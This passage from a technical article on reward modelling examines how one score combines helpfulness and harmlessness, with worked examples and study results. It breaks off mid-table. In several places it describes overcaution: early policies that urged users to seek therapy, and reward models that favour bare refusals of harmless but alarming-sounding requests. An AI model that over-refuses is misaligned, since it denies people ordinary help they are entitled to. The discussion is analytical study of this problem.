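A more realistic goal is to maximise helpfulness while keeping average safety above some minimum. Bowling and colleagues show that goals of this kind can violate both independence and continuity. For example, take three policies and require an average safety of at least 0:

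| Policy | Helpfulness | Safety | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Q | 3 | −1 | no |
| R | 0 | 2 | yes |
| Half P, half R | 0.5 | 1 | yes |
| Half Q, half R | 1.5 | 0.5 | yes |

The developer prefers P to Q because Q isn't allowed. But when each is mixed with R, the developer prefers the mixture with Q. No score can have averages that match both preferences. This doesn't settle whether the preferences are unreasonable. A developer who cares about the total amount of harm may accept the mixture with Q. One who thinks that very safe answers to some users can't make up for unsafe answers to others should instead set a limit for each answer.

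### The cycle test

For Bradley-Terry scores, the right order isn't enough, because the gaps also have to match the choice frequencies. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an exact test for whether any scores can do this. Write $\ell_{AB}$ for the log-odds that people choose A over B. If the log-odds are differences between scores, then going round any cycle of answers gives

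$$\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA} = (r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0.$$

Xing proves the converse, that if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared answers, some set of scores fits all the choice frequencies exactly. The table shows a cycle from the three-answer example used throughout, which meets this condition, and another cycle that does not.

| | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum |
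|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 1.0 (73%) | 1.5 (82%) | −2.5 (8%) | 0 |
| Fails | 0.4 (60%) | 2.0 (88%) | −0.4 (40%) | 2.0 |

In the failing cycle, the majorities are consistent. Most people prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, so the scores 2, 1 and 0 would represent the majority order. But Bradley-Terry training fits scores to the percentages. If labellers compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B ranks first because of its large win over C, although 60% of people prefer A to B. Collecting more labels wouldn't help, because training approaches these same scores with unlimited data.

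Xing's explanation for such cycles is that people pay more attention to some differences than to others. In this model, the log-odds for a pair are

$$\ell = d + m\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value that a person would see after careful thought, $m$ is the attention that reaches this difference, and $d$ is a default, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer. The failing cycle arises without any defaults if the true values are 2, 1 and 0 and attention is 0.4 for A and B, 0.2 for A and C, and 2.0 for B and C. The flaw in C might be obvious next to B but hard to spot next to A.

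The difficulty is that choice frequencies don't reveal which part of the formula produced them. If 60% of people choose A over B, the log-odds are 0.4, and all of these explanations fit:

| True difference $\Delta$ | Attention $m$ | Default $d$ | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | A is slightly better |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | A is much better, but few people notice |
| −1 | 1 | 1.4 | B is better, but people habitually choose A |

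Xing proves that for any set of true values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults fits the data perfectly. More labels of the same kind can't resolve this ambiguity, so a developer needs other evidence, such as labels from people who had more time or expert help. Even when attention is known and there are no defaults, a tenth of the attention means that it takes about a hundred times as many labels to find out which answer is better.

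Passing the cycle test doesn't rule out the worrying explanations either. If everyone shares the same preference for familiar formats, each answer gets a fixed bonus for its format. These bonuses cancel around every cycle, and the scores fit perfectly even if a well-formatted wrong answer ranks first.

To measure how large the violations are in practice, Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, treating each language model as an item with one score. Leaving out ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores can reproduce made up 4.2% of their total squared size, compared with an average of 2.5% expected from chance alone. The excess was statistically significant ($p = 0.008$), but using scores lost only about 0.001 bits of information per vote after correcting for chance. A single number per model was therefore a very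 good approximation for ranking these models. The votes covered many prompts and many people, and pooling them can create or hide cycles, so we can conclude little from this result about single answers or the role of attention.

### Weighted sums and rates of exchange

Developers who have separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness often add them with weights:

$$r = h + w\,s,$$

where $h$ is the helpfulness score and $s$ is now the harmlessness score. The weight $w$ is a rate of exchange. With $w = 2$, an answer can lose one point of harmlessness and make up for it with two points of helpfulness, whether it started out perfectly harmless or already dangerous.

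Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, object that this lets an answer make up for a serious weakness with great strength elsewhere. Their alternative compares each score with that of a reference answer and adds the results after a transformation:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i(x,y_i^{\mathrm{ref}})\big),$$

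where $r_i$ is the reward model for quality $i$ and $y_i^{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference answer for that quality. Each $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the predicted probability that people prefer the new answer to the reference on that quality. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so if the judgements are independent, $u$ is the logarithm of the probability that the answer beats both references.

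Take two answers whose scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, measured from the references, are (5, −4) and (0.4, 0.4).

| Answer | Plain sum | Log-sigmoid sum | Probability of beating both references |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, −4) | 1.0 | −4.02 | 1.8% |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 | −1.03 | 36% |

The plain sum gives a higher score to the very helpful but harmful answer, while the log-sigmoid sum gives a higher score to the one that is slightly better than the reference on both qualities. If both answers start out equally likely, KL-regularised training with a penalty weight of 1 would make the harmful answer 1.2 times as likely as the other with the plain sum, but only one-twentieth as likely with the log-sigmoid sum.

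The assumption of independent judgements is doubtful, since a person who dislikes an answer's tone may mark it down on both qualities. But however the judgements are related, the second answer is more likely to beat both references, with a probability of at least 20% compared with at most 1.8% for the first.

The log-sigmoid sum is still a single number with a rate of exchange between helpfulness and harmlessness, but the rate depends on the answer. For an answer that scores 0.4 on both, a small gain in harmlessness raises the sum as much as an equal gain in helpfulness. For an answer that scores 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, the gain in harmlessness raises it about 147 times as much. If fewer than a quarter of people prefer an answer to the reference on harmlessness, no amount of helpfulness can raise its sum above that of an answer that is level with both references.

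The value judgement now lies in the choice of references instead of the choice of weight. Wang and colleagues used variants of "I can't answer that" as the harmlessness reference. For helpfulness, they used the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on the same prompt. If the harmlessness reference scored 6 points lower, the two answers' scores would become (5, 2) and (0.4, 6.4), and the first answer would rank higher again. In experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, with other models as judges, training on the transformed sum improved helpfulness and harmlessness together more than training on the plain sum did.

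### The dispute over scalar reward

There is also a broader dispute in reinforcement learning about how much one number can express. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and colleagues went further and proposed that intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They acknowledged that agents may have several objectives, but argued that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of them.

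Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted combinations miss some good compromises. Suppose three answers have helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). No choice of weights puts the balanced answer first, because one of the extreme answers always has a higher weighted sum. Alternating between the extremes would average 5 on both qualities, but every user would get an answer that scores 0 on one of them.

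This is a good argument against weighted sums, but not against single-number scores in general. Scoring each answer by its weaker quality gives 0, 0 and 4, so the balanced answer wins. Vamplew and colleagues' lexicographic example does rule out a single number, but only when the qualities vary continuously or the choices are between lotteries.

The practical arguments for keeping separate scores are stronger. A sum of 1.0 could come from scores of (5, −4) or (1, 0), and nobody can tell which from the sum alone. A developer who keeps the separate scores can see what went wrong with a bad answer, and can change the priorities later without collecting all the judgements again. These are reasons to store several numbers, but the developer still needs a rule for choosing between answers.

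Bowling and colleagues prove exactly when the reward hypothesis is true, given a precise reading of its terms. Preferences must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and a fifth about time, which is needed because the agent receives its reward step by step. Under the fifth condition, putting the same step before two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) had found that a plain sum of rewards needs a similar extra condition. A reward model that scores a whole answer at once can take all the answer's steps into account together, so only the first four conditions matter for it.

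Given the theorem, the dispute is about its conditions. Bowling and colleagues point out that rewards with several dimensions can express more goals than a single reward can, but that each additional goal violates at least one of the conditions. Anyone who thinks rationality requires these conditions will see no loss in giving up those goals. The strongest objection to that view is about the completeness condition.

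### Values without a common unit

In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes incommensurability from incomparability, which people often confuse. Two things are incommensurable if no common unit can measure the value of both. They are incomparable if neither is better, they aren't equally good, and no other comparison holds between them. Incommensurable things can still be comparable. Even if no unit measures the value of both buying a new car and giving the money to charity, the donation can still be morally better.

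If the values have no common unit, a reward score could still rank the answers, but the difference between two scores wouldn't measure how much better one answer is than the other. If some answers can't be compared, the ranking is incomplete, and a score that ranks every answer includes comparisons nobody made.

The usual evidence that some pairs of options are not better, worse or equal is the small-improvement argument, which Chang (2002) uses in *The possibility of parity*. Suppose a writer asks a chatbot for its opinion of a weak first novel. One answer is frank, the other is kind, and a thoughtful reader finds neither better. If they were equally good, any improvement to the frank answer, such as fixing a clumsy sentence, would make it better than the kind one. But the reader may well still find neither better, so the original answers weren't equally good. Chang concludes that there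 is a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par", and numbers can't represent it because any two numbers are either equal or one is greater.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) applies this to AI. It calls pairs like the two answers to the writer "preferential gaps" and cites experiments in which people had incomplete preferences. It concludes that a utility function can at best approximate human preferences, and that learning a reward suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. It proposes instead to model decisions in three stages: a person evaluates the options separately on each value, combines the evaluations where possible, which leaves some pairs unranked, and then decides.

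Not everyone accepts the argument. Some philosophers hold that a hard choice always has a right answer that we don't know. Others, including John Broome, think that "better" is vague in these cases. If the first view is right, there could be a correct score, and the reward model would be estimating it.

### Does every choice imply an order?

The strongest reply to all of this is that, in practice, a chatbot has to say something to the writer, so it must pick one answer over the others even if it refuses to rank them. A system that always picks consistently behaves as if it had a complete ranking.

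This reply works when the goal is to produce an answer, because if two answers are on a par, either will often do. But it assumes that people choose consistently. If someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A, no ranking fits all three choices.

Reward modelling treats every pick as a judgement about which answer is better. Kangyu Wang points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) that a person who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference only while deciding. The choice looks the same in all three cases. Preference datasets make this worse. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that annotators generally have to choose one answer and can't say that the two are incomparable. Each pair they label is therefore ranked because of how developers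 collected the data, even if the annotator had no preference.

Repeated choices can show whether people are picking arbitrarily between two answers or find them equally good. Suppose people choose the improved frank answer over the original frank one 95% of the time, but split evenly between the kind answer and either frank version. The log-odds around this cycle are 2.9, 0 and 0, so the choices fail the cycle test. If labellers see each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.66 for the improved frank answer, 0 for the kind one and −0.66 for the original. Under these scores, 66% of people would prefer the improved frank answer to the kind one, but the actual split is even. These frequencies don't prove that the answers are on a par, because people who paid little attention to the difference between frankness and kindness would produce the same pattern.

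Letting annotators declare a tie would help only partly, since a tie could mean equality, uncertainty or incomparability. Kangyu Wang doubts that most people could reliably tell these apart, and suggests changing the agent instead. The agent would have several reward functions with slightly different weights, each representing an acceptable trade-off between the values. If all of them score the same answer highest, the agent prefers it. Otherwise, it treats the choice as hard and can pass it to a person. Wang reports no experiment, and passing choices to a person would not work when there is no time to consult anyone.

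For example, suppose two answers have scores of (5, −4) and (0.4, 0.4). With a weight of 0.5 on harmlessness, the first answer wins by 3.0 to 0.6, and with a weight of 2, the second wins by 1.2 to −3.0. If both weights are acceptable, the choice is hard, and it remains hard if the first answer's helpfulness rises from 5 to 5.2, as the small-improvement argument requires. Someone still has to decide which weights are acceptable. If the range ran only from 1.1 to 2, every reward function would favour the second answer, and the agent would not treat the choice as hard.

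## Helpfulness and harmlessness inside one reward model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the email address of a named town councillor. One answer gives an address, and the other declines, citing privacy. Labellers asked to pick the more helpful answer choose the first, while those asked to pick the less harmful one choose the refusal.

If a dataset contains both helpfulness and harmlessness labels for this pair, and people agree on which answer is more helpful and which is more harmless, the best-fitting score gap depends only on the ratio of the two kinds of label. With equal numbers, the gap is 0. With three helpfulness labels for every harmlessness label, it is log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of the address. Adding more helpfulness labels would widen the gap even if nobody's opinion of either answer changed.

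Even when the labels don't conflict, a single score doesn't show why a response received it. In an example from *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a reward model gives 1.23 to a short, correct explanation of what mitochondria do and −0.92 to a long one that wrongly describes them as building proteins. The gap of 2.15 predicts that 90% of people will prefer the short answer. But the long answer could have scored badly because it was wrong, because it was long or both, and the two scores don't show which.

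### Training on one value or on both

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models to study what happens when one model has to learn both helpfulness and harmlessness. They used Anthropic's 2022 preference data, which has a separate part for each. They started with six small language models, three versions of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each language model as a reward model on the helpfulness part, on the harmlessness part and on both, using three random seeds each time.

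One of their examples resembles the councillor's address. The harmless model scored a refusal higher than an informative answer, while the helpful and mixed models scored the informative answer higher. The mixed model gave that answer a lower score than the helpful model did.

The table shows average accuracies for some of the 25 tasks. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, except on Focus, where it would be right 25%.

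| Task | Harmless models | Helpful models | Mixed models | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Easy: ordinary requests | 17.8% | 87.4% | 88.4% | 0.93 |
| XSTest: requests to refuse | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% | 0.86 |
| XSTest: harmless requests that sound alarming | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% | 0.68 |
| Refusals Dangerous: dangerous requests | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% | 0.43 |
| LLMBar Neighbor: the wrong answer fits a similar request | 74.3% | 23.5% | 21.4% | 0.24 |
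| Focus: answers that stay on topic | 37.3% | 20.6% | 18.8% | 0.25 |

The last column shows how much of what the specialised models get right the mixed model also gets right. Write $C_H$, $C_S$ and $C_{HS}$ for the sets of test items that the helpful, harmless and mixed models judge correctly. Then

$$\text{retention} = \frac{|C_{HS} \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}.$$

Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. It was high for ordinary requests and for simple refusals, except on Refusals Dangerous and Do Not Answer (0.33). It was low for adversarial tasks, in which the wrong answer looks good on the surface.

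Tanwar and Atanasova are too pessimistic in concluding that joint training loses much of what the specialised models learn, because the measure sets a very demanding standard. On XSTest, the harmless models almost always score the refusal higher, and the helpful models almost always score the other answer higher. Between them they get nearly every pair right, but neither kind distinguishes a dangerous request from one that merely sounds dangerous. Averaged over the two halves of the test, they are right 52% and 51% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The mixed models average 75%, making them the best of the three on borderline requests where the two values conflict.

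The harmless models' 74% accuracy on the adversarial LLMBar Neighbor task may only show that they give low scores to anything that looks helpful, which is correct when the better-looking answer is wrong. The same models score the worse answer higher on 82% of ordinary requests. Tanwar and Atanasova instead interpret the 74% as resistance to superficially good answers.

Even when the mixed models chose correctly, their scores were closer to zero than those of the specialised models. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as a sign of weaker calibration. It does suggest smaller score gaps, but a calibrated model should have smaller gaps if its training labels conflict.

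### Shared neurons

To look for the source of the conflict inside the network, Tanwar and Atanasova examined single neurons, the units whose activations a network computes on the way to its score. They selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on helpfulness data in the helpful models, and did the same with harmlessness data in the harmless models. About half of the selected neurons were the same, compared with 30% for random selections with the same number of neurons in each layer. (The paper puts the shared neurons at under 5% of all neurons. Its own definition of overlap, the intersection divided by the union, would make them 6.7%.)

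The team then ablated different groups of neurons in the mixed models, meaning it set their activations to zero. Ablating the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10.0 percentage points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the neurons that belonged to only one of the two groups lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The mixed models therefore depend heavily on the shared neurons, but this could be because helpfulness and harmlessness both rely on the same useful information.

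The team tested that possibility with activation patching. They copied the shared neurons' activations into a mixed model, once from a helpful model and once from a harmless model. A task scored +1 if both changes moved the result in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons averaged −0.50, compared with 0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tasks, the averages were −0.04 for the shared neurons and 0.09 for the random ones.

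So the shared neurons do carry opposing information, at least on harmlessness tasks. This is unsurprising because the helpful and harmless models rank refusals in nearly opposite ways, so copying any influential part from each should pull the mixed model in opposite directions. Whether sharing neurons causes the mixed models' errors is still untested. A test would be to train a mixed model that keeps the two kinds of information apart and check whether it makes fewer mistakes.

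### Evidence from larger models

Anthropic had already studied the same conflict when it collected the data, using models of up to 52 billion parameters. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reward models trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the other kind. Larger models performed better when trained on a mixture. Giving the harmlessness loss ten times as much weight lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in the largest one.

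Tanwar and Atanasova's results show a similar pattern. On held-out comparisons from Anthropic's data, the mixed version of the smallest SmolLM2 model was about 6 percentage points less accurate than the two specialised versions, each tested on its own part of the data. The gap was about 4 points for the middle size and 1 point for the largest. The GPT-2 models show no such trend, so size alone doesn't guarantee a smaller gap.

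A larger reward model can help because the two parts of Anthropic's data contain different conversations, so no pair of answers has both a helpfulness label and a harmlessness label. A model that can tell the two kinds of request apart can follow both sets of labels, and Anthropic suggests that its models learn roughly this. With the councillor's address, both labels apply to the same pair of answers and favour different ones, so no reward model, whatever its size, can produce a single score gap that agrees with both.

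The wording of the labelling task also affects how strongly helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. For the harmlessness data, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmful answer. The labels therefore taught the reward model what to avoid, but not what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. A plain "I can't answer that" was enough for a high score. Early policies trained on these scores urged users to seek therapy when they showed the slightest displeasure. Anthropic partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and it planned to ask crowdworkers for the best possible reply instead. An answer that explains why a request is dangerous could then beat a bare refusal on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

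### What the last layer discards

Huo and colleagues tested how much information about separate qualities of an answer remains in the hidden state just before the last layer turns it into a score. They froze released reward models with 2 to 13 billion parameters and trained simple classifiers on each model's hidden states to predict labels for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

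No reward model ranked near the top on all six. A classifier on the 8-billion-parameter GPM-LLaMA-3.1 identified harmful answers with 90.9% accuracy and helpful ones with 71.1%. For RM-Gemma-2B, the figures were 54.5% and 71.7%. The two models thus retain similar amounts of information about helpfulness but very different amounts about harmlessness.

The complexity and verbosity results are less informative than they look. Several unrelated models have exactly the same accuracies, 90.9% on complexity and 82.2% on verbosity, probably because the classifiers always predicted the most common label. Even a successful classifier shows only that the hidden state contains the information, not that the score depends on it.

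Huo and colleagues also report correlations above 0.8 between these accuracies and the quality of policies trained with the reward models. The ten reward models they compared differed mainly in the amount of training data, which ranged from 50,000 to 400,000 preference comparisons. More data may have independently improved both accuracy and policy quality.

The discarded information can still be useful. In another experiment, the team measured how far each new answer's hidden state was from typical examples of the six qualities, and left the most distant answers out of policy training. The resulting policy beat its starting model in 62.5% of comparisons, against 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when the team left out the same number of answers at random.

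### How strongly the qualities go together

How much information a single number loses depends on the correlation between the qualities it combines. If a developer puts two qualities with correlation $\rho$ on the same scale and adds them, the sum captures $(1+\rho)/2$ of their combined variance. It captures all of the variance when $\rho = 1$ and half when $\rho = 0$, the same share as keeping one quality and discarding the other. When $\rho$ is negative, it captures less than half.

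Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, published such correlations for about 21,000 answers, each rated by at least three people. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) reports correlations that include safety, based on 11,892 answers by six language models. These are rank correlations, so the shares refer to the answers' ranks.

| Qualities | Data | Correlation | Share kept by the sum |
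|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and correctness | HelpSteer2 | 0.94 | 97% |
| Helpfulness and coherence | HelpSteer2 | 0.50 | 75% |
| Helpfulness and verbosity | HelpSteer2 | 0.06 | 53% |
| Practicality and safety | Device repair | 0.63 | 82% |
| Completeness and safety | Device repair | 0.27 | 64% |
| Correctness and safety | Device repair | 0.10 | 55% |

Helpfulness and correctness are almost the same quality in HelpSteer2, so one number can represent both. The two are also closely related in the older HelpSteer data. According to *HelpSteer* (2023), correctness has a correlation of 0.85 with helpfulness and alone explains 72.7% of its variance. Adding the other three ratings raises this only to 73.0%.

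The correctness of a repair answer is almost unrelated to its safety, so a score that tracked correctness perfectly would be a poor guide to safety. HelpSteer2 has no safety rating, so it can't show whether the same is true for ordinary chatbot requests. Some weak correlations may be due to noisy ratings, since annotators agreed much less about coherence than about helpfulness.

Negative relationships also occur. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) breaks a reward model down into many smaller scoring functions and finds which weights on them best predict preferences for each attribute. The correlation between weights was −0.46 for scientific rigour and chat, about 0.87 for storytelling and humour, and close to zero for many other pairs. These correlations compare weights rather than people's ratings, so they show which attributes need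 different scoring functions, but not how often the attributes conflict in real answers.

### The safety and helpfulness ceiling

If a single reward pulls a policy towards refusals, sampling more answers until one is both safe and helpful might be enough to fix it. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, with 16, 32 and 64 answers per prompt. They paired the best-scoring safe answer with the worst-scoring unsafe one and trained a Llama 3 model on these preference pairs with DPO.

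| Training data | Harmless answers | Win rate for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| Both, 16 answers per prompt | 99.5% | 54.4% |
| Both, 32 answers per prompt | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| Both, 64 answers per prompt | 99.4% | 54.3% |

Training on the combined data worked better on both measures than training on safety alone. But helpfulness stayed about 14 percentage points below the result of training on helpfulness alone, and more sampling didn't help. When the team trained on the two values one after the other, the helpfulness win rate fell below the starting model's, to between 34% and 46%.

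Huang and colleagues argue that the prompts cause this ceiling. On prompts meant to test safety, over 30% of the answers had the lowest helpfulness grade, and that share hardly changed with more samples. The constant share is weak evidence by itself, because drawing more answers from the same model shouldn't change how common low grades are. The explanation is still plausible, because a request for help with a murder has no answer that is both safe and fully compliant.

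The paper's method, MORA, therefore rewrites the prompts. A language model merges a request that tends to produce unhelpful refusals with another request that has a different aim. The developer keeps versions that lead to both acceptable and unacceptable answers, and trains on the pair of answers with the largest difference in reward. The paper reports a 4.6% improvement in average reward when both values are trained together. The merged prompts give the policy more training on answers that are both safe and helpful, but they do not remove the conflict for the original requests. Training still needs one preferred answer per pair, which MORA picks either by the sum of the rewards or by the highest reward for one quality among answers that are acceptable on the others.

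### Separate scores and the rules that join them

Meta trained two reward models for its 2023 chatbot, one for helpfulness and one for safety. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that a single model might not score both values well, and that separate labelling tasks allow more specific instructions. On Meta's helpfulness test, the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. The gap was smaller on the safety test, where the safety model was right 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. The helpfulness model's training data included some safety comparisons, so these results don't suggest that mixing the two values greatly reduces a large model's accuracy.

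Meta still had to make the value judgement even with two models. It left out every comparison in which a labeller had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer safer answers. Meta also used best-of-n sampling during training, which requires a single ranking, so a developer with two scores has to decide which one counts when the two rank answers differently.

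Another approach is to predict many qualities with one network and combine them at the end. Wang and colleagues trained reward models that predict five ratings for each answer. To train policies, they merged three of the predictions into a "goodness" score:

$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}.$$

These weights were chosen because they best separated good from bad answers on RewardBench, not because anyone had judged correctness to be worth that much. Helpfulness and correctness together receive about three quarters of the total weight, even though they are nearly interchangeable in the data.

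ArmoRM, from 2024, makes the weights depend on the prompt. As *reward-lens* (2026) describes it, the model computes 19 attribute scores $s_k$, and a second network reads the prompt and produces 19 weights $g_k$ that add up to 1. Leaving aside a correction for bias, the final score is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\, s_k(x,y).$$

Suppose the answer with the councillor's address scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, and the refusal scores 0.2 and 0.9. With equal weights, the answer with the address has the higher total, 0.70 to 0.55, but with a weight of 0.8 on safety, the refusal does, 0.76 to 0.58. The developer can look up both the attribute scores and the weights.

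Training ArmoRM takes little compute once the ratings exist. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) reports fitting the attribute scores by linear regression on a CPU and the weighting network on a single GPU, with the language model frozen in both cases. The main limitation is that the weights depend only on the prompt. If an answer to an innocent question introduces a danger, the weight on safety stays low.

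### A cost model with a fixed zero

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, replaced the weights with a limit on harm. Crowdworkers first labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model $R$. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels trained a cost model $C$, in which a higher score means more harm. For a pair in which $y_1$ is the more harmful answer, the cost model's loss is

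$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_1 C(x,y_1)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_2 C(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $s$ is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless.

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, which doesn't change when the same amount is added to both answers' costs. The other two terms push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. If both answers are harmless and have costs of 3 and 1, the total loss is 4.49. Subtracting 4 from both costs leaves the gap unchanged but lowers the loss to 0.49, because both costs are now negative. Dai and colleagues interpret zero as the cost of an imaginary answer on the border between safe and unsafe, with which the model compares every real answer.

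Ideally, the policy would maximise helpfulness without ever producing an answer with a positive cost. Because that is hard to enforce, Dai and colleagues limit the average cost instead. If 90% of a policy's answers have a cost of −2 and the other 10% have a cost of +5, the average is −1.3, so the policy meets a limit of zero even though a tenth of its answers are harmful. The developer can set a stricter limit to reduce this risk.

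To enforce the limit, training uses a multiplier $\lambda$ that increases while the average cost is too high and decreases when it is below the limit. At any given moment, the policy maximises a single number, $R - \lambda C$. If the councillor's address has a reward of 2 and a cost of 0.5, and the refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1.5, the address scores higher when $\lambda$ is below 1 and the refusal scores higher when it is above 1. The developer chooses how much harm is acceptable on average, and training determines how heavily to weigh harm against helpfulness. Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, and human evaluators found the result both more helpful and less harmful.

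Later work has mostly kept the two models and changed the limit or the cost model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) tries to meet the limit with high probability, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that also process images. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that ranking two harmless answers forces one to have a higher cost. It does, but costs of −1 and −3 satisfy both the ranking and the labels. The paper also shows two safe answers that the original cost model rated unsafe. This is evidence that the model makes mistakes, but not that the loss causes them.

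Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, set the trade-off after training. They train separate policies for and against each value, subtract the parameters of one from the other, and add the two differences to a base model, each scaled by an adjustable weight. On Llama 3.1 8B, with both weights at 1, the merged model scored 2.0 for helpfulness and 3.3 for harmlessness on Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models, compared with 1.6 and 5.4 for Safe RLHF. Users can change the balance without retraining, but they still have to choose the two weights.

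### Rubrics

Rubric-based rewards, such as RubricHub's checklist scores, became common in 2025 and 2026. They split the judgement into written criteria, each worth some points. Like other separate scores, the results for each criterion show what went wrong with an answer. But someone has to write suitable criteria for every kind of request, and a language model usually has to check answers against them.

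The points again determine how much helpfulness can offset harm. Suppose the rubric for the councillor's address gives 4 points for a correct address, 2 for naming the source and 4 for not revealing private information. If the address is on the council's website, the helpful answer gets 10 points and the refusal gets 4. If it is a private address from a leaked database, the helpful answer still scores higher, with 6 points to the refusal's 4. The developer can prevent this by giving no points to answers that fail the privacy item. But then, if the checker mistakes a public address for a private one, the best answer gets zero and ranks below the refusal.

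## One score for people who disagree

A developer who sets the points in a rubric decides how to weigh privacy against helpfulness. With a reward model trained on comparisons, that depends on the labellers, who may disagree. Suppose 60% of them value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. Everyone always picks the answer they value more. A then wins 60% of comparisons, so the best-fitting score gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of A, even though the average value is 0.6 for A and 4 for B.

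### What averaging across people assumes

B is better on average only if one unit of value means the same amount for everyone. People's zero points can differ, because they cancel just as prompt offsets do. But if we rescale each person's values so that their favourite answer gets 1 and the other gets 0, the averages become 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, which makes A better. The comparisons can't show which scale is right, because someone who prefers B and always picks their favourite will choose B whether they value it at 10 or at 0.1.

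Noisy choices would reflect some of the difference in strength of preference. If everyone chose with Bradley-Terry noise of scale 1, the first group would pick A 73% of the time and the second group almost never. A would win only 44% of comparisons, and the gap would be 0.25 in favour of B. But this calculation also compares strength of preference between people, because it assumes everyone's noise has the same scale.

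### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the labeller is or which criterion they applied. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

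They prove that pooling such comparisons ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. In an election, this rule gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. For $n$ answers to a prompt, it is the average share of people who prefer an answer to each of the others:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b).$$

Adding a third answer, C, to the 60/40 example shows the effect. C is a copy of B with one clumsy sentence, so everyone likes it slightly less than B. The 60% rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A.

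| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 1.24 |
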